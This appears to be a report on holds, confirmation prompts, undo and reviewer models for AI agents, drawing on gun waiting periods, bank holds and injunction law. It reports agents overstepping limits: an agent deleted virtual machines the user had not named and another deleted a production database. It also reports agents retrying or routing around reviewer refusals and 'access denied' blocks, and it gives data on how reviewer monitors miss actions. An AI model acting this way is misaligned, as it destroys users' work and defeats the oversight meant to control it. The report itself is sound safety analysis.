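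A state that chooses to adopt a waiting period may also be changing in other ways. To reduce this problem, Luca and his coauthors looked separately at the Brady Act, a federal law that from 1994 to 1998 imposed a five-day wait on 19 states that had not chosen one. Gun homicides again fell by 17%, and gun suicides by 6%. Killings by other means did not change significantly, so would-be killers do not seem to have switched weapons. The homicide result held in every version of the analysis, but the suicide result disappeared when the model allowed each state its own long-term trend.

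Luca and colleagues suggest several ways a wait could reduce killings. The buyer's rage might pass, or the opportunity might. People who want a gun only for a short-lived bad purpose might not bother to buy one. The data record deaths but not motives, so Luca and colleagues can't tell which of these happened. The Brady Act complicates this further, because its five-day wait existed to give the police time for a background check. The analysis adjusts for whether a state required checks, but a delay that someone uses to look up a criminal record differs from one in which the buyer simply waits.

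Later research has not settled the size of the effect. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024) estimated the effects of six kinds of gun law together. Its best estimate was that waiting periods reduced firearm suicides by 2% and firearm homicides by 1% from the fifth year after a state introduced them. The 95% range for homicides runs from a 13% fall to a 14% rise, which includes no effect but excludes the earlier figure of 17%.

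The research organization RAND regularly reviews this literature, and its latest edition (RAND, 2026) covers 207 studies, up from 67 in the first. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that the review finds moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce firearm suicides and total homicides, and limited evidence that they reduce total suicides and firearm homicides. RAND gave the same two "moderate" ratings in *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020).

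Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S*, analyzed county records from 1959 to 2019 and estimated that waiting periods cut firearm suicides by 12%. Each additional day of waiting was associated with a further reduction. If that is right, it suggests that the time itself reduces suicides, rather than the inconvenience of buying, because a buyer makes the same number of trips to the shop whether the wait is two days or seven. The finding doesn't isolate the effect of reflection, since a longer wait also gives family and doctors more time to notice a crisis.

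These estimates warrant caution. The overall reduction is 0.92 deaths per 100,000 people, but the reduction for white people is 14.4. White people made up at least three-quarters of the US population throughout the period, so a fall that large among them would by itself have lowered the overall rate by more than ten. The repeal results are also odd, because firearm suicides rose by 4.5% after states abolished their waiting periods, while suicides by other means rose by 12.6%. A law about buying guns can't easily explain the larger increase, so something else was probably changing in those states. Hadah and colleagues acknowledge that the repeal results need further investigation.

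*Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*, a summary from the social science data archive ICPSR, describes the other study, by Arnold and Priestley (2025). The study found that waiting periods reduced gun suicides by about 5% and all suicides by about 2%. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without such a law, so a delay is much less useful when people can get the same thing sooner nearby.

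Waiting also has drawbacks for people with a good reason to hurry, such as a woman whose former partner has threatened her. The campaign group Giffords cites an analysis of nearly a million first-time gun buyers in California, which found that no buyer or person living with one died by homicide during the state's ten-day wait. GVPedia's *Research Rewind*, also an advocacy publication, quotes the study's conclusion that these buyers were "not at appreciable risk".

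That is only partly reassuring. A million people waiting ten days each add up to about 27,000 years of waiting. At an ordinary US rate of around five homicides per 100,000 people a year, one or two of the buyers would have died by homicide in that time. A result of zero therefore rules out a greatly increased risk among buyers in general, but it is weak evidence about the few who faced a specific threat. It also doesn't count injuries or fear during the wait.

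### Banks that hold payments

Holds on bank transfers are the closest human equivalent of a hold on an agent's action. Reflection is probably the least important of the three effects here, because a person who pays a scammer is usually misinformed rather than angry. The scammer may also stay on the phone throughout, explaining why the bank's warnings are wrong. The delay helps mainly if someone who recognizes the scam gets involved.

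| Country | What triggers the hold | Length | What can happen meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, since October 2024 | The payer's bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer | Until the end of the fourth business day at the latest, instead of the next one | The bank questions the customer or contacts the police |
| Singapore, since October 2025 | Digital transfers within 24 hours would take more than half the balance of an account holding at least S$50,000 | At least 24 hours, unless the bank rejects the transfer | The customer hears from the bank or has second thoughts |
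| South Korea, since 2012 | A large transfer arrives, currently 1 million won (roughly $700) or more | 30 minutes before the recipient can take the money out at a cash machine | The victim notices and asks the bank to freeze the account |

British banks can use the longer limit only if they suspect fraud, and they have to tell the customer about the delay and cover any interest or charges it causes. Singapore's rule applies whether or not the bank suspects fraud, so it covers scams that look entirely normal to the bank, but also customers moving their savings to buy a flat.

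Singapore has gone further in involving a second person. Since July 2025, the police have been able to order banks to restrict the account of anyone they reasonably believe is about to pay a scammer. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can renew it. The government argued for this power because some victims go on paying even after they have had time to reconsider and officers and relatives have told them the truth.

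In South Korea, transferred money arrives immediately, but the recipient must wait half an hour to withdraw it from a cash machine. An honest seller can see that she has been paid and hand over the goods. Few honest recipients need the cash within that half hour, but a thief does, because the victim may call the bank at any moment. Even a short delay can be worthwhile if it hinders wrongdoers much more than everyone else.

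The savings from these holds are much harder to establish. In the UK, the power to hold suspicious payments began in the same month as the rules that make banks reimburse most victims, which gave banks a second reason to stop fraud. According to UK Finance, the banks' trade body, losses from scams in which customers sent the money themselves were about £451 million in 2024, slightly less than the year before. They then rose by about 12% in the first half of 2025. Neither movement shows what the holds achieved, because scammers, banks and the law were all changing at once.

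Scam losses in Singapore fell by about an eighth in the first half of 2025, before the 24-hour hold began in October, so anyone who compared the years before and after that date would probably credit the hold with part of a decline that had already begun. A better test would compare similar transfers from accounts just above and below the threshold, such as those with S$49,000 and S$51,000.

National fraud statistics also leave out legitimate payments that arrived late, though they include the money criminals stole and often the money banks saved. If a bank holds 100 transfers and five are scams, it delays 95 legitimate payments. For most of those customers the delay is a nuisance, but one may lose a house because the deposit came on Tuesday instead of Monday.

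### What software does with the time

Of the three effects, reflection transfers worst to an AI agent. A language model that gets the same input hours later draws on the same range of possible answers. It may not propose the same bad payment again, but it could also have given a different answer a second later.

In one set of tests, language models showed humanlike biases, such as risk aversion and confirmation bias, in half of the experiments and appeared less biased than people in the other half. The causes are still uncertain, but the likely ones are the text the models learned from and the human feedback that shaped them, neither of which changes during a waiting period. Asking a model to check its work may well catch an error, but the improvement comes from the extra computation, not the wait.

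The user, however, can still cool off. Suppose she has just read an insulting email from a client and tells her office agent to cancel the contract and explain exactly why. She would need half an hour to find the contract and write the letter herself, and she might delete some of it along the way. The agent needs a few seconds, so a short hold would restore some of that time. The experiments with the ultimatum game give only mixed support for expecting her to change her mind, but a ten-minute hold does little harm when the message isn't urgent. It should apply to instructions like this one and not to routine messages, where she has nothing to reconsider.

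The benefit of new information carries over much better, provided that some arrives during the delay. Before the agent sends $20,000 to a new supplier, someone can call the supplier on a number from an earlier contract and confirm the account details. The hold can end as soon as the call is over, whether that takes five minutes or two days. A fixed 24-hour hold without the call would repeat the mistake of the doorstep rule, whose three days usually ran out before the goods arrived. Delaying the confidential attachment helps only if a person or a program opens the file and checks it against the list of recipients.

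Software can supply some of this information. A bank's system can check that the payee's name matches the account, and a second model can compare an order with the user's original request. But if the second model is given only the first one's summary, it may repeat the same error, as happened with Citibank's three approvers. It needs a source the first model did not use, such as the user's own words or the supplier's previous invoices.

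A second person also has to know about the hold. The surveys of buyers suggest that a right in small print does little and that asking people a direct question has more effect. A notice in an agent's activity log resembles small print. A user who never opens the log is protected only if the action lapses without her approval, but then a payment she wanted to make may be cancelled because she was too busy to approve it.

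Requiring approval therefore works partly by adding effort. In Myers's results, the two-trip laws had their largest effects where the trip was hardest, rather than where women were least certain. An approval step that takes effort will similarly stop the tasks of users who are traveling or overworked, whether or not the agent has made a mistake. A firm might see its agents make 9% fewer payments after it introduced such a step and conclude that it had prevented errors. To find out, it would have to check how many of the abandoned payments were mistakes.

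Delays and repeated steps hardly burden an agent, which can fill in a form twice, wait three days and return the minute the period ends. This weakens existing protections that depend on people finding such steps tedious. For example, a rule that makes a customer log in again the next day to raise her transfer limit gives her time to think, but it may do nothing if her agent logs in for her without her knowing.

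An agent may also get around a hold without intending to. If one tool waits an hour before sending a payment and another sends it at once, an agent trying to finish its task may well pick the faster one, much as gun buyers near a state border could drive to a shop in the next state. Railway's 48-hour undo window had a similar gap, because it covered the dashboard but not the interface that the PocketOS agent used. A hold therefore has to cover every tool that can produce the same effect, including general-purpose tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that the agent could use to reach the bank's website.

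## Confirmations, holds and undo in working agents

In May 2025, OpenAI's browser agent Operator asked its user to confirm before it finalized a transaction, refused the highest-risk tasks, and required the user to supervise it in a "Watch Mode" on sensitive websites such as email.

Coding agents run so many commands that asking the user about each one is slow, so developers now try to ask less often. OpenAI wants its coding agent, Codex, to run low-risk everyday actions without interruption and stop for review before higher-risk ones. Codex works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the network. When it needs to act outside the sandbox, the user can approve that one action or all actions of the same type for the rest of the session. Session-wide approval reduces the number of prompts, but a user who grants it after seeing one harmless deletion also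 approves later deletions she hasn't seen.

### Telling the agent when to ask

The simplest way to get a confirmation is to instruct the model to ask for one. OpenAI gives its deployed agents a confirmation policy that specifies when to pause for the user's approval, such as before making purchases or sending certain messages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares models with and without the policy on tasks in realistic email, messaging, sales and project software. The tasks are designed to invite mistakes, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files, but each has a safe solution.

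| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with it | GPT-6 Astra without the policy | GPT-6 Astra with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

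Some of the specific rates exceed the overall rate, so they presumably cover only the tests that offered that particular opportunity.

For the older model, Sol, the policy cut unauthorized transactions by four-fifths but data leaks by little more than a third. A likely reason is that a purchase ends at an easily recognized checkout page, while a leak may look like an ordinary attachment. Leaks are also harder to repair than purchases. For Astra, the newer model, the policy made little difference overall and none to leaks. Astra without the policy also did better than Sol with it, so better training helped more than better instructions.

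OpenAI had earlier published separate scores for how well Sol asks for confirmation while operating a computer. Sol scored 0.98 out of 1 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 for other cases. If these are the shares of cases in which it asked when it should have, about one in fifty financial transactions that needed confirmation went ahead without it. The 7.4% in the table is worse, but it comes from tests built to mislead the agent.

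An agent can also get approval for one action and then take another. In an incident from OpenAI's internal monitoring, a user authorized Sol to delete three named virtual machines (simulated computers that run on shared hardware). Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking, killed their running processes and forcibly removed working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work may have been lost. The PocketOS agent also guessed at its target, but Sol had a real approval, which it applied to machines the user hadn't named.

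An agent that asked users to confirm every action would score perfectly on confirmation tests but be useless. OpenAI therefore also tests for "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations", a behavior it found in an earlier model and lists as deceptive.

### Staged changes and snapshots

A confirmation is more informative when the agent has already worked out exactly what it will do. Course slides from UT Austin give the example of an agent with live credentials and the goal "fix grades and notify everyone". If it starts at once, it is still deciding which grades to change and whom to notify as it edits records and sends messages. The slides recommend staging the change instead. The agent prepares the full list of edits and messages, a person approves it, and the software checks that nothing has changed before carrying it out. The approval applies to a digest, a short code computed from the list,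 so if the agent later alters even one grade, the code no longer matches.

Staging would help a reviewer catch the office agent's mistake with the confidential attachment, if the approval screen shows the file itself and every recipient's address. A one-line summary such as "send the report to customers" would hide the mistake.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) describes a related device, a transaction buffer, which holds a change in memory and then commits or discards it. Metere's software treats a file edit as reversible if it passes through the buffer and irreversible if it bypasses it. This classification is easy to automate because the software only has to check whether the edit went through the buffer. Delayed sending applies the same idea to messages. If an outbox holds each email for ten minutes, a mistake is easy to cancel, but only if somebody checks within that time.

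Snapshots let an agent act before anyone reviews its work. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" that lets it edit files in the project folder without review, on the grounds that the user can inspect the edits through version control, such as Git. Version control protects only work the user has committed. OpenAI tests whether its models overwrite changes that testers have planted in the files. Its model Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding this, slightly below its predecessor's 0.88. An agent that edits freely should therefore save a copy of each file just before changing it, including any uncommitted changes.

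### Taking back part of the work

Users often change their minds halfway through a task. Restarting is safe but wasteful, and continuing may leave bookings that contradict the new request. *Revisable by Design* proposes that the agent find its earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions. The agent then keeps everything before that action, reverses or compensates for what it can from that point on, and makes a new plan for the rest.

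In one test run, the agent had taken nine steps towards an indoor dinner when the user asked for an outdoor barbecue. It kept the first eight steps, compensated for the ninth and continued.

That run comes from StreamBench, an experiment with 1,008 runs of the model DeepSeek-V3. The agent used simulated tools to plan an event, arrange travel or publish a report. Partway through, it received an instruction that contradicted something it had done. Another model then graded the outcome from 1 to 5.

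| Response to the new instruction | Average grade | Actions discarded per run |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 |
| Follow it from now on, without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Take back work from the first conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything possible and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Know it from the start, for comparison | 3.79 | 0 |

Restarting discarded 14.6 times as many actions as undoing only the conflicting part, and the difference in their grades could be due to chance. Following the new instruction without undoing anything achieved nearly three-quarters of the improvement over ignoring it. Also undoing the conflicting part added a modest gain, though the grades may understate it, since a lower grade for a duplicate hotel booking doesn't capture what the user pays for it.

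Two details weaken the headline figure. Partial undo saved finished work but used more computation than restarting, about 137,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) against 117,000. The average of less than one discarded action also suggests that the new instruction usually arrived immediately after the action it contradicted. A user who notices the problem an hour later will have more to undo, and outsiders may already have relied on what the agent did.

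### How much freedom users give

The best evidence on everyday use is Anthropic's February 2026 study. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its API and had its model, Claude, label each one. By these labels, 0.8% of the calls were irreversible, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% had a human in the loop in some way.

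The 73% is an upper limit. Anthropic checked samples by hand and found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, but was nearly always right when it reported no involvement. Involvement "in some way" also doesn't mean that a person approved that particular call. Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

Anthropic could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full auto-approval about 20% of the time, while those with around 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Yet experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

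That is plausible, but other explanations fit the same numbers. Claude Code asks for approval by default, and some newcomers may not have found the setting to change that. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who disliked the agent probably left long before their 750th session, so the remaining users would be more trusting.

Watching also suits some actions much better than others. A programmer who sees the agent editing the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version. But the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and stopping an agent cannot recall an email it has already sent. For the few steps that are hard to stop in time or undo, oversight therefore depends on the agent pausing first. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and 11% of its stops were to get approval before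 acting. Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

The study covers only Anthropic's customers in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude labeled each call separately, and its labels can't be used to distinguish real actions from tests, so an agent that appeared to trade cryptocurrency may have been trading in a simulation. Anthropic also couldn't see whether a customer's staff reviewed the agent's work later.

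### Why 0.8% of calls can come from a fifth of the tools

Waghmare and Sufi's registry lists 21.5% of tools as irreversible, about 27 times the share that Anthropic found among tool calls. Weighting each tool by how often agents use it removes most of the gap. Suppose one of an agent's five tools, or 20%, is irreversible because it sends email. The agent reads and edits files 124 times while preparing a report, then emails the report to a client. One call in 125, or 0.8%, is irreversible.

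Anthropic's sample exaggerates this effect. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same file dozens of times, and a task with a hundred calls was a hundred times as likely to appear in the sample as a task with one. The labels also differ, because the registry's are based on the worst a tool can do, while Claude judged what each call seemed to be doing in context.

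The low percentage offers little reassurance, because a single task can involve many calls. The agent in the example takes an irreversible step in every task it finishes. At a rate of 0.8% of calls, up to 40% of tasks contain an irreversible call if tasks average 50 calls and the irreversible ones are spread out.

### Do people read the prompts?

Users of Claude Code accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic describes approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% alone doesn't prove this, because a careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Better evidence would be how people respond to the rare requests they should refuse.

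Anthropic compared human review with an automated check in a trial with 1,053 paid testers, according to the website Unless, which took the figures from Anthropic's announcement that it was making auto mode the default in Claude Code. In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions. Human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and the automated check caught 89%. The automated check blocked 800 commands that a person had already approved, while people blocked six that the check would have allowed.

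These numbers are consistent if each tester faced one dangerous command. People would then have stopped about 143 commands and the automated check about 937, with 137 stopped by both. Adding the human reviewers to the automated check would then have raised the total only from about 937 to 943.

Anthropic sells the product that did best in this comparison, and people paid to test software may click through prompts faster than people whose own files are at risk. Even so, a person would have to be several times more careful than these testers to match the automated check. A firm that relies on its staff to approve each action should plant harmful requests and count how many the staff refuse.

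### A second model as reviewer

In auto mode, file reads and searches run without review, as do edits inside the project folder. Nearly everything else, including system commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer, goes to a reviewing model unless the user has set a narrow rule to allow it. The model first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, erring towards blocking. If it decides to block, it reviews the same material again and reasons through the decision in writing.

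Anthropic measured each stage on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases where an agent went beyond what its user wanted.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick look only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick look, then a second look at whatever it blocked | 0.4% | 17% |

The second look by the same model removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also released some actions that the first look had rightly stopped. It covered only the actions the first look had stopped, so it could not catch mistakes the first had missed. A firm that cared only about catching mistakes would do better with the quick first look alone, if its staff could tolerate 850 false alarms per 10,000 actions instead of 40.

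With 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%. The test also excludes mistakes that nobody noticed, because its cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized that an action was dangerous but thought the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions to fix this, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

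The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. The reviewer did worse on the overreach cases when it had the extra material. This counts against asking an agent to check its own work in the same conversation, where it can still see its earlier justifications.

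Cursor, the company whose tool deleted the PocketOS database, gives its reviewer more information. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the reviewer can open files before deciding, because a command to run a script may be safe or unsafe depending on what the script contains. They also ran the same cases repeatedly. If the reviewer allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, they usually found that the reviewer's instructions were too vague. A single approval of a borderline action may therefore be due to chance.

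Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and about 7% of chats lead to at least one interruption of the user. Gomes and McPeak publish no miss rate for it. OpenAI reports that its Codex reviewer approved 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox in a sample of requests that users had approved. This figure shows how rarely the reviewer blocks requests that users approve, but it doesn't measure how often the reviewer stops a mistake. OpenAI also reports that sessions with the reviewer stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval.

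### After a refusal

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer way to do the task without involving the user, so a false alarm often leads only to a retry. This works if the agent respects the refusal. In a test by OpenAI, Sol tried to get around the reviewer in 5% of runs at its highest effort setting, mostly by retrying a similar command. It exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer in 0.3% of runs, while Astra did neither.

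Astra complied less often when the obstacle came from its surroundings, such as an "access denied" message. In 19% of runs, it looked for another way to carry out the blocked action, compared with 64% for Sol. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran them without its other safeguards. But such obstacles are common in offices, and a locked folder protects a file less well against an agent that treats the lock as a technical problem.

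Developers therefore limit the number of refusals. Claude Code stops and asks the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in total, or shuts down if no user is available. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex stops after three in a row or ten among its last 50 reviews. The user can then overrule a refusal. This brings back human approval, but only for one specific action that the software has already marked as suspect.

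### Replaying an approval rule on old runs

Rules about reversibility can also determine when an agent should stop. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs from two public tests of agents and marked every call at which a given rule would have required approval. Of these runs, 949 contained malicious instructions planted for the agent to find, and the other 1,209 were benign.

Waghmare and Sufi compared a simple rule, which pauses whenever the agent changes something, with their own classifier and its guard against sending out data the agent has read. An attack succeeded in 47 runs, and they could identify the action responsible in 29 of them.

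| Rule | Harmful actions paused, out of 29 | Pauses in benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on severe actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Pause on any change | 18 | 1,895 |
| Classifier with the leak guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, but treating web visits as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The guard caught 11 more harmful actions than the simple rule and paused nine more times, but all 11 catches depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible disclosure. That treatment is reasonable, since an agent can leak a password to whoever runs a site by adding it to the end of the web address. The replay therefore supports guarding web access after an agent has read private data, but it gives no evidence that the rest of the classification catches more attacks than the simple rule.

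A pause prevents harm only if a person recognizes the attack and refuses the action. The recordings continue as if nobody had intervened. If people refused as rarely as the testers in Anthropic's trial, 29 pauses would stop about four of the attacks. All the recordings come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already old in late 2026, and newer models are much harder to hijack with planted instructions.

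Both rules would have tired users with frequent prompts. The guard paused about 22% of all calls in the benign runs, and of the 770 benign runs in which the agent had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a prompt. Saving a copy before each private file change made only 15 pauses unnecessary, 14 of them in the attack runs, so the benign total fell by one. Few of the recorded tasks involved additions to private files, and an agent that mostly edits documents would benefit more.

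### Fewer prompts, better placed

Every harmless approval prompt teaches the user to click "approve". Gomes and McPeak write that people stop reading carefully after enough repetition, and Metere expects busy operators to approve everything if they are prompted for every irreversible call. Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every action, since this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic and Cursor have a commercial interest in agents that stop less often, but the trial suggests that they are right about the prompts.

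One reply is that there are too many prompts, and that people will read one if it is rare and concerns something important. Metere would ask only about what nobody has checked beforehand. For example, agents can load skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts. A person would have to approve every irreversible action by an unchecked skill. A skill that had passed adversarial tests could take the irreversible actions on its declared list without approval, and the software would log each one.

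This would remove many prompts, but it wouldn't prevent the mistake a user would most regret. Even if tests show that a mail skill does nothing except send mail to the addresses it receives, the agent can still use it to send an attachment to the wrong person.

How much a reversibility rule reduces prompts depends on the agent's work. If an office agent's calls resembled Anthropic's sample, asking only about irreversible ones would mean one prompt in 125 calls. Waghmare and Sufi's runs include many customer-service tasks where the agent's job is to change an order, and even the rule that pauses only on severe actions stops one call in eight.

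Software could also predict the user's answer and ask only when it is unsure. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues studied what influences people's decisions about data access and used the findings to automate permissions. A system trained on people who approve by habit could learn to do the same, so its examples should come from decisions that people had time to think about.

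Cursor and OpenAI have shown that they can reduce interruptions, but not that people read the remaining prompts more carefully, which is the most important evidence still missing from the reply. A user who sees one prompt a week, always harmless, might approve the next one as automatically as a user who sees many. A fairly simple experiment could settle this by planting the same dangerous request among five prompts for some users and among five hundred for others.

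The wording of a confirmation prompt matters as well as its timing. Citibank's warning appeared at the right moment, but it didn't state the amount, so it looked the same whether the bank was paying the interest or the whole loan.

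## A rule for deciding which actions to delay

Even a well-worded prompt interrupts somebody, so a firm has to decide which actions require one. Judges face a similar choice when one side asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the other side from acting until the court can decide the case. They have to choose quickly and on incomplete evidence, and either choice may cause irreparable harm.

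### A judge's formula

In June 1985 Hospital Products, a small maker of surgical staplers, treated its contract with its US distributor, American Hospital Supply, as over and told dealers so. American Hospital Supply was holding between $10 million and almost $30 million of unsold staplers, which dealers might refuse to buy. The distributor had sued for breach of contract, and a judge ordered Hospital Products to honor the contract until trial.

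Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, upheld that order on appeal and expressed the choice as a formula. A court should grant a preliminary injunction only if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the chance that the claimant will win at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the claimant if the court refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the court grants it. Each side of the formula multiplies the probability of a mistake by the harm it would cause. Suppose a claimant has a 40% chance of winning and would lose $10 million without the order, while the order would cost the defendant $5 million. Refusing the order has an expected cost of $4 million (40% of $10 million), and granting it has an expected cost of $3 million (60% of $5 million), so the court should grant it even though the claimant will probably lose the case.

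Harm is irreparable if the final judgment can't put it right. Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, gives the example of a trade secret, since an order against disclosing it is useless once the defendant has disclosed it. Losing money is usually reparable because a court can award damages. The distributor's loss counted as irreparable mainly because the manufacturer was insolvent and probably couldn't have paid. The manufacturer's losses were largely reparable because the distributor had posted a $5 million bond to cover them if the order turned out to be wrong. Whether a loss is reparable can therefore depend on who would owe the money, as with a mistaken transfer to an old supplier or to a stranger.

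Judge Swygert, dissenting, pointed out that the majority never assigned a number to any of its variables. Mullenix (1987), in *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, rejected the approach as "Benthamization", after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wanted to calculate pleasures and pains. Bray quotes a deeper objection from the legal scholar Douglas Laycock, that each variable covers a range of possible developments with different probabilities, so a single number can't represent it even in theory. Laycock did think the formula helped judges by specifying how the factors relate, and Posner claimed little more for it.

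In a 2008 case about naval sonar, the U.S. Supreme Court made injunctions harder to get by holding that a claimant must show that irreparable injury is likely, not just possible. Lynch's *Preliminary Injunctions in Public Law* (2023) says that a few federal appeals courts read the decision strictly and changed decades of their own precedent. In 2024 a trial judge paused a land exchange for a power line through a Wisconsin wildlife refuge, partly because construction might be hard to undo. ELR's *National Wildlife Refuge Ass'n v. Rural Utilities Service* (2024) reports that the appeals court reversed the order because the judge had not found that the claimants were likely to win.

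The older formula suits agents better. If an agent sends the wrong attachment once in 200 emails, no single email is likely to do harm, but holding the ones with confidential attachments may still be worthwhile. Courts have good reason to demand more, because an injunction coerces someone who may have done nothing wrong, whereas a firm that holds its own agent's email mostly inconveniences itself.

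### What waiting is worth

Economists reached a similar idea by asking what a decision-maker gives up by acting now. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied choices such as whether to develop a natural area. If the owner preserves it this year, she can still develop it next year, but if she develops it now, she can't preserve it later.

Suppose the site would be worth $200 million as farmland and either $300 million or $50 million as forest, with equal probability. The forest is worth $175 million on average, so an owner who has to decide today should clear it. If she can learn the forest's value by waiting a year, she will keep it if it is worth $300 million and clear it if it is worth $50 million, leaving her with land worth $250 million on average. Waiting gains her $50 million, minus whatever the farm would have earned that year.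 Economists call this gain quasi-option value.

Delaying an action helps only through what the owner learns in the meantime. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the environmental model is mathematically equivalent to a later theory of business investment, and that in both, postponing gains nothing unless information arrives during the delay. This is why a payment hold should come with a phone call to the supplier.

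The gain from waiting has to be measured, and it may be modest. OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. For an agent's developer, too, a careful estimate of the possible loss will probably matter more than a refined theory of waiting.

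### The holding rule

An injunction stops an act outright, while a hold only gives someone a chance to find a mistake, so a rule for agents needs a term for that chance. The following rule is this report's own adaptation of the injunction formula and of option value, and no court or standards body has adopted it. Hold an action when

p × q × L × (1 − u) > c

- p is the chance that the action is a mistake
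- q is the chance that the hold catches the mistake
- L is the loss if the mistake goes through
- u is the share of that loss that someone can expect to recover afterwards
- c is the cost of holding the action, including the reviewer's time, the delay and any correct actions that the reviewer wrongly stops

Without a hold, the expected loss is p × L × (1 − u). With one, only the mistakes the reviewer misses get through, so the expected loss falls to p × (1 − q) × L × (1 − u), but the hold adds a cost c. The hold is worthwhile if p × q × L × (1 − u) is greater than c.

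L × (1 − u) corresponds to Posner's irreparable harm because it excludes harm that a later step can repair. The q term represents learning during the hold. If the hold brings no new information about the action and no fresh review of it, q is zero and waiting has no value.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) uses a related rule for agents that rely on stored information. Its gate lets an action proceed only if the expected loss is no greater than the cost of not acting. The expected loss must also stay under a fixed ceiling, and the probability of a loss above that ceiling must be small. This last condition is useful for a firm that could absorb many small losses but not one enormous one, because the expected loss can be low even when an enormous loss is possible.

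### The four actions

The table applies the rule to the office agent. All the inputs are assumptions, including that a hold catches half of all mistakes and costs $1, or about 90 seconds of someone's time at $40 an hour. The $500 for the file is the cost of rewriting it if no earlier version survived.

| Action | p | L | u | Expected saving from a hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a private file | 2% | $500 | 0.98 | $0.10 |
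| Buying the ticket, while the buyer can still cancel | 2% | $400 | 0.95 | $0.20 |
| The same ticket after 24 hours | 2% | $400 | 0.1 | $3.60 |
| Transferring $20,000 to a new payee | 1% | $20,000 | 0.2 | $80 |
| Emailing the confidential attachment | 0.5% | $50,000 | 0 | $125 |

The agent should edit the file and buy the ticket immediately, but delay the transfer and the email. The email has the lowest error rate in the table, but delaying it is the most valuable because the possible loss is large and nobody can recover any of it.

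The agent should check the ticket with the user after buying it. Holding the purchase would cost $1 to save $0.20. Once the cancellation period ends, the same mistake costs almost the full fare, so a check just before then is worth $3.60. The agent could buy the ticket immediately and ask the user at hour 20 whether Tuesday is the right day. This takes as much of her attention as a hold, but she can't lose the fare while she thinks, and she can read the airline's confirmation instead of the agent's summary of the planned purchase.

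The 0.95 in the table applies only if somebody notices a wrong ticket in time. If the agent buys the ticket on Friday night and the user is offline until Sunday, the expected recovery is close to 0.1 from the moment of purchase. The agent should therefore wait until she is back online before buying, unless the fare is about to rise.

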